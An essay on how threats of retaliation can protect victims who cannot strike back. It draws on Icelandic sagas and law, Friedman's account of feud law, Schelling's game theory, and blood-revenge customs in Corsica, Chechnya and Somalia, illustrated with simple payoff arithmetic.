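# Deterrence by Retaliation When the Victim Cannot Strike Back

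## What a threat of retaliation needs, and what death or weakness takes away

Deterrence means preventing an act by making whoever might commit it expect to lose more than he gains. In its 1988 National Security Strategy, which the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute quotes, the Reagan administration similarly said that deterrence works by persuading adversaries that the costs of aggression "will exceed any probable gains". Much of the theory dates from the Cold War and concerns nuclear states, which could expect to hit back even after a terrible attack. Many other victims cannot. A murdered man cannot avenge himself, a frail one would lose the fight, and an infant does not know that anyone has robbed him. A threat of retaliation can protect such people only if someone else will carry it out.

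Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no police, so private people had to bring the case against a killer and enforce the verdict. In the Icelandic Saga Database's *The Story of Hrafnkell, Frey’s Priest*, an 1882 English translation of a medieval saga, the chieftain Hrafnkell kills his shepherd Einarr for riding a horse that Hrafnkell had vowed no one would ride without his permission. Einarr's father, Thorbjörn, a poor man with a large household, asks for blood payment, the compensation a killer owed to the victim's side (wergild, in early Germanic law). Hrafnkell answers that he never pays it to anyone, but he considers this killing worse than his others and offers to keep Thorbjörn in meat and milk, set up his remaining children and look after him in old age. Thorbjörn wants an umpire to decide the terms instead. Hrafnkell takes that as a claim to be his equal, and the talks end.

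Thorbjörn needs help to punish Hrafnkell. His brother has money but will not start a quarrel with him. His nephew Sámr, who knows the law, takes over the case out of kinship and against his own judgement. At the national assembly Sámr asks the chieftains for support, and each refuses because they owe him no favour and everyone who has gone to law against Hrafnkell has lost. Only Thorkell, a chieftain's son lately back from Constantinople, is willing to help. His brother Thorgeirr has about seventy men at the assembly, and Thorkell argues to him that they would lose no honour if Hrafnkell beat them, since he beats everyone, and would gain a great deal if they won. Thorgeirr gives in. The brothers' followers crowd the court so that Hrafnkell cannot get near enough to defend himself, and the court sentences him to outlawry, which means that anyone may lawfully kill him and no one may help him.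 Hrafnkell rides home and carries on as before, until a party of eighty arrives at his farm to enforce the sentence.

The saga is a thirteenth-century literary work about events in the tenth, so it is weak evidence about any real Hrafnkell. It is better evidence of what its audience would have accepted as a natural reason to help or to refuse, and most of the reasons in it concern what an enforcer stood to lose or gain. Hrafnkell is the attacker, the party a threat was supposed to stop. Sámr and the two brothers are enforcers, people who retaliate or collect payment on the victim's behalf. Thorbjörn had a claim, a recognised right to demand payment or take revenge, from the moment his son died, but for most of the story he had nobody both strong enough and willing to press it.

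### Defence, deterrence and compensation

Deterrence here means making an attack not worth attempting, while defence means making it fail. Strategists often call both "deterrence". Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, separates deterrence by denial, which convinces an adversary that he cannot get what he wants, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces him that the harm from the response will outweigh his gains. Glenn Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, analysed deterrence and defence together because earlier writers had kept them apart and a state has to balance them. If the victim is already dead, denial has failed, and only the prospect of punishment could have saved him.

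The economist Thomas Schelling shared the Nobel prize in 2005 for his work on conflict. According to the prize announcement, which Indiana University reproduces, he showed that being able to retaliate may be more useful than being able to resist an attack. This offers some hope for the weak, because a person who could never keep an attacker out of his house may still be safe in it if the attacker expects retaliation afterwards.

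Compensation repairs a loss that someone has already suffered. One payment can both compensate and deter, since the silver a killer hands over hurts him and helps the dead man's family. But a fine paid to a king deters without compensating anyone, and widows can be compensated from a charitable fund that deters no one. Hrafnkell's offer to Thorbjörn shows a less obvious way to compensate without deterring. The offer was generous, and Sámr remarks that he never knew Hrafnkell to offer anyone so much. Yet Hrafnkell alone had set the amount and could have offered nothing, as he had after earlier killings. Since he could decide what to pay each time, the prospect of paying gave him little reason not to kill again.

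### Two conditions

Suppose that an attacker stands to gain 40 ounces of silver from a wrong, and that the payment for that wrong is 100 ounces. He keeps the 40 in any event, and pays the 100 only if somebody makes him. The attacker is deterred if

chance of enforcement × penalty > his gain,

which here means that enforcement must be likelier than 40%. The chance that matters is the one the attacker believes in. A reliable enforcer whom he has never heard of does not enter into his sum.

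Now suppose the victim is an old man without allies, who would win his case one time in ten. The attacker can expect to pay 10 ounces on average, which leaves him 30 ahead. To deter him at those odds, the payment would have to exceed 400 ounces, and an attacker who owns 50 could not pay that.

The other condition concerns the enforcer, who acts if

his expected reward > his expected cost.

The enforcer's reward can include silver, reputation, or the safety of being known to retaliate. Enforcement takes time and money, and the enforcer risks injury and revenge from the attacker. The old man can expect to collect 10 ounces by suing. If he values the time, money and risk involved at 15 ounces, he will not sue, and an attacker who knows this will put the chance of enforcement at zero instead of one in ten. Whether the attacker is deterred therefore depends on whether the enforcer expects to gain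 by acting. If a neighbour who wins six times in ten took up the same claim, the attacker would lose 60 ounces on average, more than his gain, but the neighbour would need a reason to take it up.

Aristotle described much of this in the *Rhetoric* (in English at the Internet Classics Archive). He wrote that people do wrong when they think they will escape discovery, or will be discovered but not punished, or will gain more than the punishment takes from them. The chance of punishment is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of enforcement after discovery. An attacker who expects discovery half the time, and enforcement in eight out of ten of those cases, faces a 40% chance of punishment, which is exactly the break-even point. Aristotle's likely victims include people without friends, people who speak badly in court, and foreigners and small farmers, who cannot wait for a trial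 and will settle for very little. The enforcer's condition fails for all of these people.

A threat can deter even if it is not certain to be carried out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the essay that accompanied the prize, describes two countries disputing a piece of territory, one of which can commit itself to mobilising its army if the other does. It deters the other country as long as it is likely enough to mobilise. Schelling thought an uncertain threat was often better, partly because a threat is easier to believe when carrying it out is less risky for the country making it. But Schelling's country chooses to leave its response uncertain, while the old man cannot raise his chance above one in ten.

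Some evidence suggests that real killers and avengers made calculations of this sort. Science News' *Big Viking families nurtured murder* describes a study by the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar and others of three Icelandic family sagas, in which 66 of 1,020 people caused 153 deaths. Killers had on average at least twice as many relatives by blood and marriage as their victims, and the men who killed most often had the greatest advantage. This fits attackers choosing victims with few potential avengers. It may also partly reflect the sagas, which follow prominent families and may leave out relatives of minor characters. *Conflict and cooperation among the Vikings*, by Dunbar, Clark and Hurst, found that families were more likely to settle for blood money when they stood to lose more by taking revenge, as the enforcer's condition would predict.

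Both conditions assume that people weigh consequences, and not everyone does. Aristotle himself noted that weak-willed people take the pleasure now and leave the pain for later. Hrafnkell gained no silver by killing Einarr, and he says he would have forgiven him if not for his vow. Keeping a vow could count as a gain, but then nobody can tell in advance whether 100 ounces is enough to outweigh it.

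### Reasoning backwards from the harm

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would have reason to carry it out once the harm is done. Game theorists test for this by working backward from the final decision. Suppose a farmer announces that he will burn the barns of anyone who robs him. Burning them would cost the robber 100 ounces, but the risk and trouble would be as bad for the farmer as losing another 60, and he would recover nothing. After a robbery, he would therefore do better to stay at home. A robber who stands to gain 40 ounces can work this out beforehand, so he expects no penalty and robs the farmer.

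The farmer's threat would pass a looser test. In a Nash equilibrium, each party's plan only has to be the best reply to the other's. "I will burn your barns if you rob me" and "in that case I will leave you alone" meet that standard, because a farmer whom nobody robs never has to burn anything and so loses nothing by his plan. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that such equilibria may rest on threats that would never be carried out. Reinhard Selten's stricter test, subgame perfection, requires each plan to remain the best one from every later point in the game, including points the players do not expect to reach. The farmer's plan fails this test because burning the barns would not be his best choice after a robbery.

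Most victims of crime resemble the farmer. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), a discussion of a book on unusual legal systems, argues that someone whose house is burned down has little economic reason to punish the arsonist, because jailing him does not bring the house back. A right to collect payment from the arsonist gives the victim such a reason.

Another remedy is commitment, an arrangement or disposition that makes someone carry out a threat that would otherwise not be worth carrying out. A general who burns the bridges behind his own troops commits them to fight. Anger can commit a single person in the same way. The economist David Friedman points out in *Feud Law* that vengefulness looks irrational after the fact and can easily get the avenger killed, but a man known for it gives others a reason not to wrong him. If the farmer is known to be vengeful, his threat to burn the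 barn becomes believable.

Commitment makes a victim willing to retaliate, but the old man lacks the strength. Even if he swore to sue at any cost and the whole district believed him, the attacker would still expect to lose only 10 ounces. A man who will be dead is in an even worse position, because he cannot act at all when the time comes to retaliate. However fierce he is while alive, and whatever he swears, he has nothing to threaten a killer with on his own.

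In Schelling's analysis of nuclear strategy, as the Academy summarises it, deterrence works only if the retaliatory weapons survive the attack, so a state that wants to prevent war should shelter its missiles rather than its cities. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the means of retaliation survive, even if the victim does not.

### Four ways of being unable to retaliate

Victims who cannot strike back fall into four groups, which lack different things.

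**Dead victim, with survivors.** The victim can do nothing, but his survivors know who killed him and may be strong enough to retaliate. They still need a reason to act, because the farmer's reasoning applies to them too: killing the killer will not bring their brother back. Many legal systems gave kin a reason by letting them inherit a claim to payment.

A victim who is alive but weak, like the old man without allies, cannot win by himself. But he knows who wronged him, wants redress, and can speak for himself. He can also agree to terms with somebody stronger, as an Icelander could by handing over his claim in return for a share.

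Some victims cannot retaliate because they do not know they have been wronged or are unable to act. An infant heir does not know that his guardian is stealing from him, and a man in a coma cannot hire a champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill, where only the rock's mass and the slope matter, with kicking a person down it, where the kicker must also consider how the person will respond, unless he is unconscious, bound or otherwise incapacitated. An attacker can treat an incapacitated victim much as he treats the rock. Somebody else has to notice the harm and decide to act without being asked, and the victim cannot check whether this champion has cheated him. A healthy adult can be in the same position for a single wrong if the attacker hides it well enough.

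If the attacker kills everyone in the group who might inherit the claim, nobody is left to whom he owes anything. Aristotle quotes a proverb for speakers who want to argue for killing the sons along with the father: "Fool, who slayeth the father and leaveth his sons to avenge him." Relying on survivors is therefore risky, because the better a family is at avenging its dead, the more reason an attacker has to kill them all, if he is strong enough. Only someone outside the group, or some arrangement that outlasts it, can then threaten him.

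A victim can move from one group to another, where the same remedies no longer work. Handing a claim to a strong neighbour works for the old man while he lives, but a comatose man cannot hand over anything. Humans facing AI systems far more capable than themselves could end up weak, unaware of the harm, or all dead.

### Friedman's four requirements

The familiar answer is to leave enforcement to the state, as Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hobbes's government as an agent whom the people hire to punish anyone who breaks a promise. That works where a state exists and is stronger than the attacker. Friedman studies societies that managed without a state by using what he calls feud law, a legal order in which private people respond to wrongs by threatening revenge, within shared rules. He summarizes its logic as "If you wrong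 me I threaten to harm you unless you compensate me." He argues that a society must meet four requirements for this to work as law.

1. *The threat must be more believable when the attacker has really done wrong.* Otherwise it serves an extortionist as well as it serves a victim. It would also deter badly, because an attacker cares only about the cost that his attack adds. If he runs a 30% risk of having to pay 100 ounces even when he harms nobody, and a 60% risk when he does, then attacking adds 30 ounces to his expected losses and 40 to his gains.
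2. *Something must make it likely that the enforcer will carry out the threat despite the risks.* This is the farmer's problem, and it becomes more acute when the attacker promises to retaliate in turn.
3. *The system must enforce the rights of the weak as well as those of the strong.* Friedman's own example is an elderly man with no allies who faces an aggressor with half a dozen friends. The dead and the incapable belong here too, although the dead also raise the second requirement in a severe form, since a commitment has to outlast the person who made it.
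4. *There must be a way to end the feud.* If every act of enforcement counts as a new wrong, each killing calls for another, and the expected cost to enforcers climbs until nobody sensible will take a case.

Friedman holds that real feud systems have met all four, but the sagas suggest that these systems did so imperfectly. In the three sagas that Dunbar's group studied, about 18% of the men mentioned were killed, though sagas are mostly about feuds, so they probably overstate the rate.

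Hrafnkell's case eventually failed the fourth requirement, and then the third. Sámr could have killed Hrafnkell but spared him, on condition that he give up his farm and his followers and never raise a claim over it. Thorkell warned Sámr that he would regret this. Hrafnkell moved across the district, grew rich again and waited. Six years later, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Hrafnkels saga*, he killed Sámr's brother Eyvindr without paying any wergild, surprised Sámr in bed, and took back the farm and the chieftaincy. Sámr rode west to ask Thorkell and Thorgeirr for help a second time. They offered him a place to live near them but would not fight Hrafnkell again.

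## Giving the claim to the victim's kin

When Hrafnkell killed Eyvindr, Eyvindr's relatives gained a claim against him, as the relatives of any free Icelander would have. The right to prosecute a killer passed down the family much as land did, usually to a son or a brother, who had reason to fear that the killer might attack him too.

### From the killing to the verdict

The Icelandic laws of the period survive in a collection called Grágás, or "Grey Goose". Its main manuscripts date from the late thirteenth century, but historians assume that most of the rules applied in the twelfth. Under these laws, a killer first had to announce what he had done. Miller (1983), in *Choosing the Avenger*, notes that the law distinguished an acknowledged killing from murder, which meant a concealed killing. The difference mattered to the heirs because they could not sue until they knew who the killer was.

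One person then took charge of the case as its *aðili*, or principal. This was a duty as well as a right, because he had to prepare and present the case or hand it to someone who would, as Love, Larsson and colleagues explain in *A Lexicon of Medieval Nordic Law*. For a killing, according to Jochens in *Gender symmetry in law?*, the role went first to the victim's son, provided he was freeborn, a lawful heir, over sixteen and mentally able to manage his inheritance. If there was no such son, it went to the father, then to a full brother, a half-brother and finally an illegitimate son. One manuscript adds that it could never fall to a woman.

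The chieftain of the killer's district then called a panel of five, nine or twelve men to decide the case at the assembly. A principal who won could collect payment or, if the killer would not offer enough, have him outlawed. The principal and his friends then had to carry out the sentence themselves. Under a rule in Canadian Mysteries' *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás*, a set of translated extracts, the family of an Icelander killed abroad could prosecute the killer in Iceland even after a foreign settlement, unless the principal himself had agreed to it.

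More people could receive compensation than could sue for it. In a part of Grágás that Jochens thinks is ancient, the dead man's father, sons and brothers share three marks of silver, of a total of just over fifteen, and male relatives as distant as fourth cousins receive smaller sums. If he had none of these closest relatives, an unmarried daughter takes the three marks. Another clause, in Canadian Mysteries' *Female Inheritance, Grágás*, gives a mother a third of the compensation for a legitimate son, which she shares with his brothers by the same father. Women could therefore have a large stake in a case, although only a man could bring it.

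*Eyrbyggja saga* contains a story about how women lost the right to sue. Some men killed a chieftain named Arnkell, who had no wife or children and whose brothers-in-law were dead or abroad, so his two sisters prosecuted. They got only one man outlawed, for three years, which was a poor result for so prominent a victim. The leading men of Iceland then barred women and boys under sixteen from bringing such cases. Jochens does not take this as reliable history. If something like it did happen, the new rule would have helped victims who had capable male cousins, but not those whose only family was their sisters. *The Law of the Westgoths*, a medieval law from western Sweden, made more allowance for heirs who could not act alone. The nearest relative on the father's side named the killer together with the child heir, and a widow with a child in her lap could name him herself.

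### Blood or silver

Other legal systems also let the victim's heirs decide the killer's fate, though the choices differed. Friedman quotes a Hittite law from the second millennium BC that lets the heir decide whether the killer dies or pays, and adds that "the king shall have no role in the decision". In Islamic law the victim's kin prosecute. If the killing is a capital offense, they may retaliate or accept blood payment instead, but for other killings they may take only payment.

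Jewish law made the victim's heir, called the avenger of blood, responsible for executing the killer once a court had ruled the crime capital. A reader of Friedman's essay thinks a passage in the Book of Numbers limits an older custom by setting aside cities of refuge, where a man who had killed by accident could stay until the congregation judged between him and the avenger. This seems likely, since a killer would not need refuge from an avenger who already waited for a verdict. In the mountains of northern Albania, the customary code known as the Kanun made revenge a duty of the men in the victim's family. Resta's *Vendetta* (2015), a study of twentieth-century Albanian feuds, treats the values behind them as negotiable, so the duty may have been less rigid in practice than it sounds.

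These choices affect how credible the threat is. An heir who can only kill bears the risk and recovers nothing, like the farmer who threatened to burn the robber's barn. An heir who can also take silver has a reason to press the case even if he feels no anger. The right to kill still helps him, because a man whose life is at stake will pay more than one who faces only a lawsuit. But the dead man has no say in the bargain, and an heir who is poor, frightened or not grieving much may settle for a sum too small to have deterred anyone.

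### A family of two and a family of ten

Friedman says the victim's relatives in Iceland had two incentives to enforce the claim. Enforcing it could bring them a considerable amount of money, and it gave anyone who might want to kill another family member a reason not to. The two incentives work differently in small and large families.

Suppose a killer gains 40 ounces of silver from his crime and the blood payment is 100 ounces, as in the earlier example. Each relative who helps press the case raises the chance of collecting by eight percentage points, but spends time and takes risks that he values at 3 ounces. The family divides the payment equally, and a man who stays home still gets his share. One family has two surviving men and the other has ten.

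| | Family of two | Family of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of collecting if all turn out | 16% | 80% |
| Killer's expected payment | 16 ounces | 80 ounces |
| Killer's expected result | 24 ounces ahead | 40 ounces behind |
| What one man adds to his own expected share by turning out | 4 ounces | 0.8 ounces |
| What turning out costs him | 3 ounces | 3 ounces |

Both brothers pursue the claim, since each gives up 3 ounces to gain 4, but the killer still comes out ahead. Six of the ten would be enough to deter him, yet each man who joins adds 8 ounces to the expected payment and keeps only a tenth of that. He does better to leave the work to his cousins, and if all ten do so, the killer pays nothing.

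The warning can solve this problem because every member of the family gets the full benefit of added safety, whereas silver has to be divided. Suppose each man who goes also makes every member of his family safer, and each member would pay 2.5 ounces for that safety. One of the ten then gets 3.3 ounces of benefit from going, at a cost of 3, so he has a reason to go. Large families should therefore care more about the warning than about the money. The margin is only 0.3 ounces, though, and a man who thinks one more rider won't frighten anyone will still stay at home.

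Icelandic law eased the difficulty by naming one principal. If a killing went unprosecuted, everyone knew which son or brother had failed to act. But he still needed men to ride with him, and most of them stood to get much less than he did. The payment list extends to fourth cousins, but the saga examples of recruiting that Miller cites extend only to second cousins once removed. This is roughly what one would expect if relatives with tiny shares tended to stay away. Some close relatives needed pushing too. Miller compares the ghost of Hamlet's father with Þorgerð, a woman in *Eyrbyggja saga*. Both must get somebody to act for a dead man, and both use part of his corpse, or a likeness of it, to do so.

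### Corsican families who did not take revenge

Nineteenth-century Corsica had a reputation as the home of the vendetta. *Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica* (Wilson, 2019) counts at least 65 feuds over the century and puts the island's homicide rate around 1890 at four or five times that of the next most violent French department. Corsica is therefore where we would most expect relatives to have avenged each other reliably.

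The sociologist Roger Gould went through the island's court records to see what people there did. According to Broadstreet, a blog about history and political economy, he found that acts of revenge were rare. His *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity* argues that scholars overestimate how often groups fight because they assume that hostility to outsiders is enough to make members take part. A later article, *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display*, treats vengeance as a deliberate penalty for collective aggression rather than something custom demanded after every injury. Even a brutal murder brought revenge only when the way it happened raised doubt about whether the victim's family would stick together.

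That pattern fits the arithmetic above. If outsiders already believe a family will stand together, avenging one more death adds little to its safety, so each man can let it go. But if a killing suggests that outsiders think they can kill its members safely, everyone in the family has something to lose if it goes unavenged. Corsica also had French courts, however, and some relatives who took no revenge may have left the killer to the prosecutor.

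*Blood Revenge in Civil War*, by Souleimanov, Siroky and Colombo, argues nearly the opposite, that men who owe revenge hardly consider leaving it to others, because a man who fails to avenge a relative brings lasting contempt on himself and his family. A source told Syria Direct that in Syria, people may call a clansman a coward and refuse to marry him if he will not go along with his clan. Such a penalty would outweigh the 3 ounces in the example many times over. But much of the paper's evidence comes from people who did take up arms, so it underrepresents the cousins who stayed at home. Contempt probably reduces shirking without ending it.

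### Counting a killer's relatives

If kin deter killers, people with few kin should be in more danger. Palmstierna, Frangou and colleagues tested this in *Family counts*, the study of three Icelandic sagas mentioned earlier. They traced the blood relatives and in-laws of everyone in the sagas and compared the killers with their victims. The killers had twice as many blood relatives as their victims, and also twice as many in-laws. In-laws matter because they share an interest in the couple's children, and in several sagas they prosecute cases or take revenge.

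A few men did much of the killing, and averages can hide such extreme cases. Science News reports that six men, who killed between five and nineteen people each, accounted for about 45% of the killings. Another 23 killed two to four people, and the rest killed once. Unlike the frequent killers, men who killed once came from families only slightly larger than their victims'. The researchers suspect that repeat killers wanted land and chose people whose families could not hit back. They suspect that insults or goading set off many of the single killings, in which case the killer probably did not weigh the size of the victim's family first.

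How far to believe this depends on the historical accuracy of the sagas, which Jochens calls "notoriously problematic". The stories are set between about 900 and 1100, but most of the surviving family sagas were written in the thirteenth century. Popular Science's *For Vikings, Murder Was A Family Affair* reports that the researchers trusted the sagas because they often confirm one another and were almost always written within living memory of the events, but the second reason is hard to accept given those dates. Genealogies may have survived better than conversations, since families had reasons to remember them. Even so, if the sagas leave out relatives of minor characters, the distortion would be greatest for the frequent killers, who are main characters. A comparison between victims and equally prominent men who survived would be more convincing.

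As with Hrafnkell's story, the sagas are better evidence of what their audiences found natural than of what happened. Those audiences evidently found it natural that men with large families killed men with small ones.

### Fear of revenge in recent civil wars

Blood revenge also occurs in modern times. Souleimanov and colleagues searched the web in four languages for cases in 195 countries and found at least one between 1971 and 2021 in 62 of them. In one case, American soldiers accidentally killed two Iraqi girls in late 2003, and their unit then came under mortar fire from a nearby village that had shown no insurgent activity before. Although the villagers could not have defeated the American army, their attacks led the Americans to approach a local mediator and pay the agreed blood payment. The mortar fire stopped immediately.

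The custom can restrain people before anyone dies. A Chechen clan leader quoted by Souleimanov and colleagues describes it as a way for families to live side by side in peace. CACI Analyst (2016) similarly describes how Chechen clans kept one another in check by protecting their own members, while each clansman had to consider the consequences of breaking customary law.

In wartime, fear of revenge has more often influenced fighters through threats to their families. The Moscow Times' *Kadyrov's Blood Feud Is a New Escalation in His Power Play* (2024) explains that Chechen custom lets avengers target any adult man in a killer's family, whereas Islamic law permits revenge only on the killer. Governments have likewise threatened rebels' families. One man in Dagestan, a Russian republic next to Chechnya, said he had stayed out of the insurgency to protect his family. The Chechen insurgent leader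 Magomed Khambiyev changed sides while the authorities were holding dozens of his relatives. Syrian officers who deserted said many soldiers stayed in the army because the regime would otherwise kill or harm their families. These threats changed whom people fought and killed, but the stronger side made most of them.

There is less evidence that fighters spare people whose relatives would avenge them. The clearest statement is in *Counter-Terrorism* (2013), on the military news website StrategyPage. It says that the families of dead Islamist fighters' victims sometimes kill the fighters' sons so that the boys cannot grow up to take revenge. A boy is in more danger if he has no uncles or cousins who would avenge him. This matches the pattern in the sagas, but it is a general remark with no count of cases.

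The overall figures give little reason to think that the custom keeps countries peaceful. Of 160 civil wars in the past fifty years, 110 took place in countries that Souleimanov and colleagues class as having blood revenge. Those wars were deadlier on average, by a factor of more than two according to the paper's introduction and one and a half according to its results. Weak governments may explain both the feuding and the wars, so the comparison does not show that revenge caused the extra deaths. There is better evidence that it caused some of them in *Blood Revenge and Violent Mobilization*, for which Souleimanov and Aliyev (2015) interviewed people who had fought in or witnessed the Chechen wars. They found that many Chechens joined insurgent groups to avenge dead or injured relatives, whom the threat of revenge had failed to protect.

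### When the killer is a relative

Inheriting the claim works badly if the killer belongs to the same family. If an Icelander with no sons and no living father is killed by his only brother, the order in Grágás gives the killer the right to prosecute himself. If the father is alive, the case falls to him, and he has to choose between leaving one son unavenged and ruining the other. Payment does not help much, because the relatives who owe the silver are largely the ones who would receive it.

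In the Old English poem *Beowulf*, Hæthcyn kills his brother with a stray arrow. Their father, King Hrethel, can neither take revenge nor accept payment, and he dies of grief.

In the three sagas, according to Science News, no killer was a cousin or closer blood relation of his victim, and only one victim was a killer's sister-in-law. If fear of avengers were the only thing that held people back, killings of relatives should be common, since they are the safest to commit. Affection must explain part of the restraint, and self-interest may explain some of the rest, because a man who kills his brother also loses one of the people who would have avenged him. But Dunbar and colleagues, who used historical accounts from Viking Scotland as well as Iceland, found that people were more willing to murder relatives when they had a lot to gain.

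Marriage created milder versions of the same conflict. Miller describes a man named Styr who fought beside his cousins against a party that included his son-in-law and grandson. He killed one of his son-in-law's men, then changed sides and killed one of his cousins' followers to balance the first killing. The anthropologist Max Gluckman argued that people with ties to both sides have an interest in settling a quarrel, and families did arrange marriages for that purpose. Miller thinks the families knew that such marriages would seldom prevent violence but believed they made peace more likely.

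*Penance, Murder, and the Sanctity of Close Kinship* (Traves, 2024) shows from English and Frankish texts of the ninth to the eleventh centuries that kings and churchmen treated killing a relative as a separate offence, much graver than other killings. One response was penance, which a priest could impose on a man whose own family would never have retaliated against him.

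## Finding an enforcer for people who are weak or have no kin

A man killed by his only brother needs someone outside the family to act for him. So do a traveller whose relatives live overseas and the frail old man in the earlier example, who would win his case one time in ten. An outsider has no relative to avenge and no inherited claim, so he will usually want something in return, and the victim may have little to offer.

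### Handing the claim to a stronger neighbour

Icelandic law let a victim transfer his claim to someone else. In Friedman's account, an old man who expects a beating on his way to court gives the claim to a friend or neighbour who can enforce it, and they split the money.

In the earlier example, the attacker gained 40 ounces of silver and owed 100, but suing was not worthwhile for the old man. A strong neighbour would win the case four times in five. If the neighbour keeps half of what he collects, he can expect 40 ounces, or 20 after spending 20 on the case. The old man can expect the other 40 without having to pursue the case himself. The attacker's expected loss rises from 10 ounces to 80, twice what he gained.

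The attacker pays the same 100 ounces however the old man and his neighbour divide it. A quarter would just cover the neighbour's costs. If several strong men nearby want the case, the old man may keep nearly three-quarters, but if there is only one, that man can ask for almost everything.

Sharing the payment also makes the neighbour easier to bribe. A neighbour who gets half expects to gain only 20 ounces by going to court, while the attacker expects to lose 80. The attacker can therefore offer him 30 in private to drop the case. The neighbour is 10 ounces better off, the attacker keeps 10 of the 40 he took, and the old man gets nothing. A neighbour who had bought the claim outright would expect to gain 60 ounces in court and would not settle for less. Settling would then take more than the 40 ounces the attacker gained from the wrong. So an outright sale deters better than a share, if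 the old man can find a buyer willing to pay in advance and risk losing the case.

Neighbours will also refuse some cases. At these odds and costs, a man on half shares will not take a claim worth less than 50 ounces, and even a man who keeps everything needs a claim worth more than 25. A thief who takes one sheep from each of ten frail farmers may therefore never face a lawsuit unless somebody combines the claims. Neighbours will also not pursue an attacker with almost no property, because there is too little to collect. They will avoid an attacker whom few people can beat, since a neighbour on half shares needs at least a 40% chance of winning.

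### Volunteers who want a reputation

Some enforcers confront an aggressor on behalf of a weaker victim without asking for money. Friedman finds examples in the Icelandic sagas and in accounts of the Comanche, a people of the southern Great Plains. He attributes their help to the status it earns them. A man who forces a wrongdoer to pay rises in other people's esteem even if the wrong was done to somebody else.

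The anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel, whom *Reputation and Punishment* quotes, wrote that a Comanche man who let a legal wrong pass looked "lily-livered" rather than magnanimous. Adultery with his wife, or taking her away, was a challenge he could not ignore without losing face. Other people ridiculed him to push him into acting, but only once the wrong was public. A weak husband therefore faced mockery if he did nothing and a fight he would lose if he acted. A champion could rescue him and impress the people who had been mocking him, but only if they knew about the wrong.

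This kind of reward favours some victims over others. Thorkell took on Hrafnkell partly because losing to him was no disgrace. Suppose a volunteer spends 10 ounces on such a case, winning adds 60 ounces' worth to his reputation, and losing does not hurt it. With a 30% chance of winning, he can expect to come out 8 ounces ahead. Against a petty bully, winning might be worth only 5 ounces, while losing would be a humiliation worth 40. Even with a 90% chance of winning, he would expect to gain only half an ounce's worth of reputation after spending the same 10 ounces. Volunteers may therefore come forward against notorious men and ignore petty ones. Even the notorious man has little to fear, because a 30% chance of paying 100 ounces is an expected loss of 30, which is less than the 40 he gains from the offence.

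Volunteers are also hard to count on twice. When Sámr went back to Thorkell and Thorgeirr, they had already had their triumph and would not take up his fight again. Experimenters have since tested whether ordinary bystanders will punish on a stranger's behalf, but those bystanders are in a different position from a Comanche champion, who acted in front of people he would live among for the rest of his life.

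### Groups that exist before anyone is hurt

An old man who looks for help only after he is robbed has to take whatever terms he can get. He would do better to arrange help beforehand, when nobody yet knows who the next victim will be. Somalis do this through dia-paying groups, which consist of men related through their fathers. *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (2023) defines them as small social units that are collectively responsible for their own security and agree to compensate other groups for harm their members do. When someone wrongs a member, the others have a right to part of the damages. According to Friedman, this gives them the same reasons to press the claim as Icelandic kin had, namely money and reputation.

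*Reforming Somali Customary Justice* (Peterson and Zaki, 2023) surveyed 408 clan elders in Somalia and Somaliland, who put the average size of a group at about 1,200 men. A group has to be big enough to raise the 100 camels due for a killing, and Peterson and Zaki compare membership to insurance. A frail man who belongs to a group has more than a thousand others behind him and does not have to persuade them to take an interest in his case.

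He does depend on the other members turning out, and a group of 1,200 has the same problem as the family of ten, on a much larger scale. Peterson and Zaki value 80 camels at roughly $40,000. Divided equally, that is about $33 a man, which is too little to make anyone face armed men. Members have better reasons to turn out, since each of them may need the group next, and a group that lets a killing pass invites more. Elders call on the members, argue the case of the one who needs help, and settle the terms with the other side's elders.

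Occasionally a group formed for another purpose has acted as the enforcer. The historian Guy Halsall, whom Friedman quotes, notes that early medieval monasteries sometimes behaved like an injured family, making a great show of their anger and their right to revenge in order to get reparation. A monk had left his relatives, but his monastery would still exist after he died.

The group keeps a large part of the compensation it collects. *The recognition of Xeer Issa* (2025), an article on Somali customary law, or *xeer*, says that payment for a theft or an assault usually goes to the victim's clan as a whole. EUAA's *Individuals involved in blood feuds/clan disputes and other clan issues*, a briefing from the European Union's asylum agency, adds that relatives who see the money go to the wider group may take revenge later, even though the killer's side has paid in full.

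Women fare worst. A woman belongs to her father's group, but she does not pay into it and is not a full member. Peterson and Zaki had heard from earlier research that women who survived sexual assault sometimes never learned how much the group had collected, and received a fraction of it or nothing. They described cases to the elders and asked what the people most affected would be able to do. These are the shares who thought each person could take part:

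| | Attend the hearing | Speak and give evidence | Hear the reasons for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male shop owner, after a theft | 64.8% | 71.7% | 76.6% |
| Female shop owner, after a theft | 38.6% | 45.5% | 68.3% |
| Woman, after a rape | 6.7% | 13.3% | 54.8% |
| Widow, after her husband's killing | 12.7% | 14.3% | 63.5% |

The true figures for female shop owners may be lower. The elders answered the theft question about a man first and then about a woman, and Peterson and Zaki suspect that some were embarrassed to admit a difference. A woman in this system may have an enforcer strong enough to make a rapist's clan pay, so the threat can still deter. But she has little control over whether the group presses her claim, or for how much, and may receive none of the money.

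### Hosts who must avenge a guest

When a traveller was away from his own group, the Albanian Kanun required his host to avenge him if he was killed. A man could forgive the killing of his own father or brother, but not that of his guest. The duty lasted until the host had seen the guest on his way and turned back.

Under Bedouin custom, a person in danger can similarly enter a man's tent and ask for his protection. Bedouin say that anyone who then harms that person has blackened the protector's face, and the offender owes the protector a payment on top of whatever he owes the victim.

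Both customs turn a wrong against a friendless stranger into a wrong against his host, a local man with relatives of his own. The host then has his own claim against the attacker, who cannot count on the wrong going unanswered. If the host ignores the claim, he loses face with his neighbours, who may also doubt whether he would defend his own family. Pursuing it can bring years of feuding on his sons for the sake of someone he met that evening.

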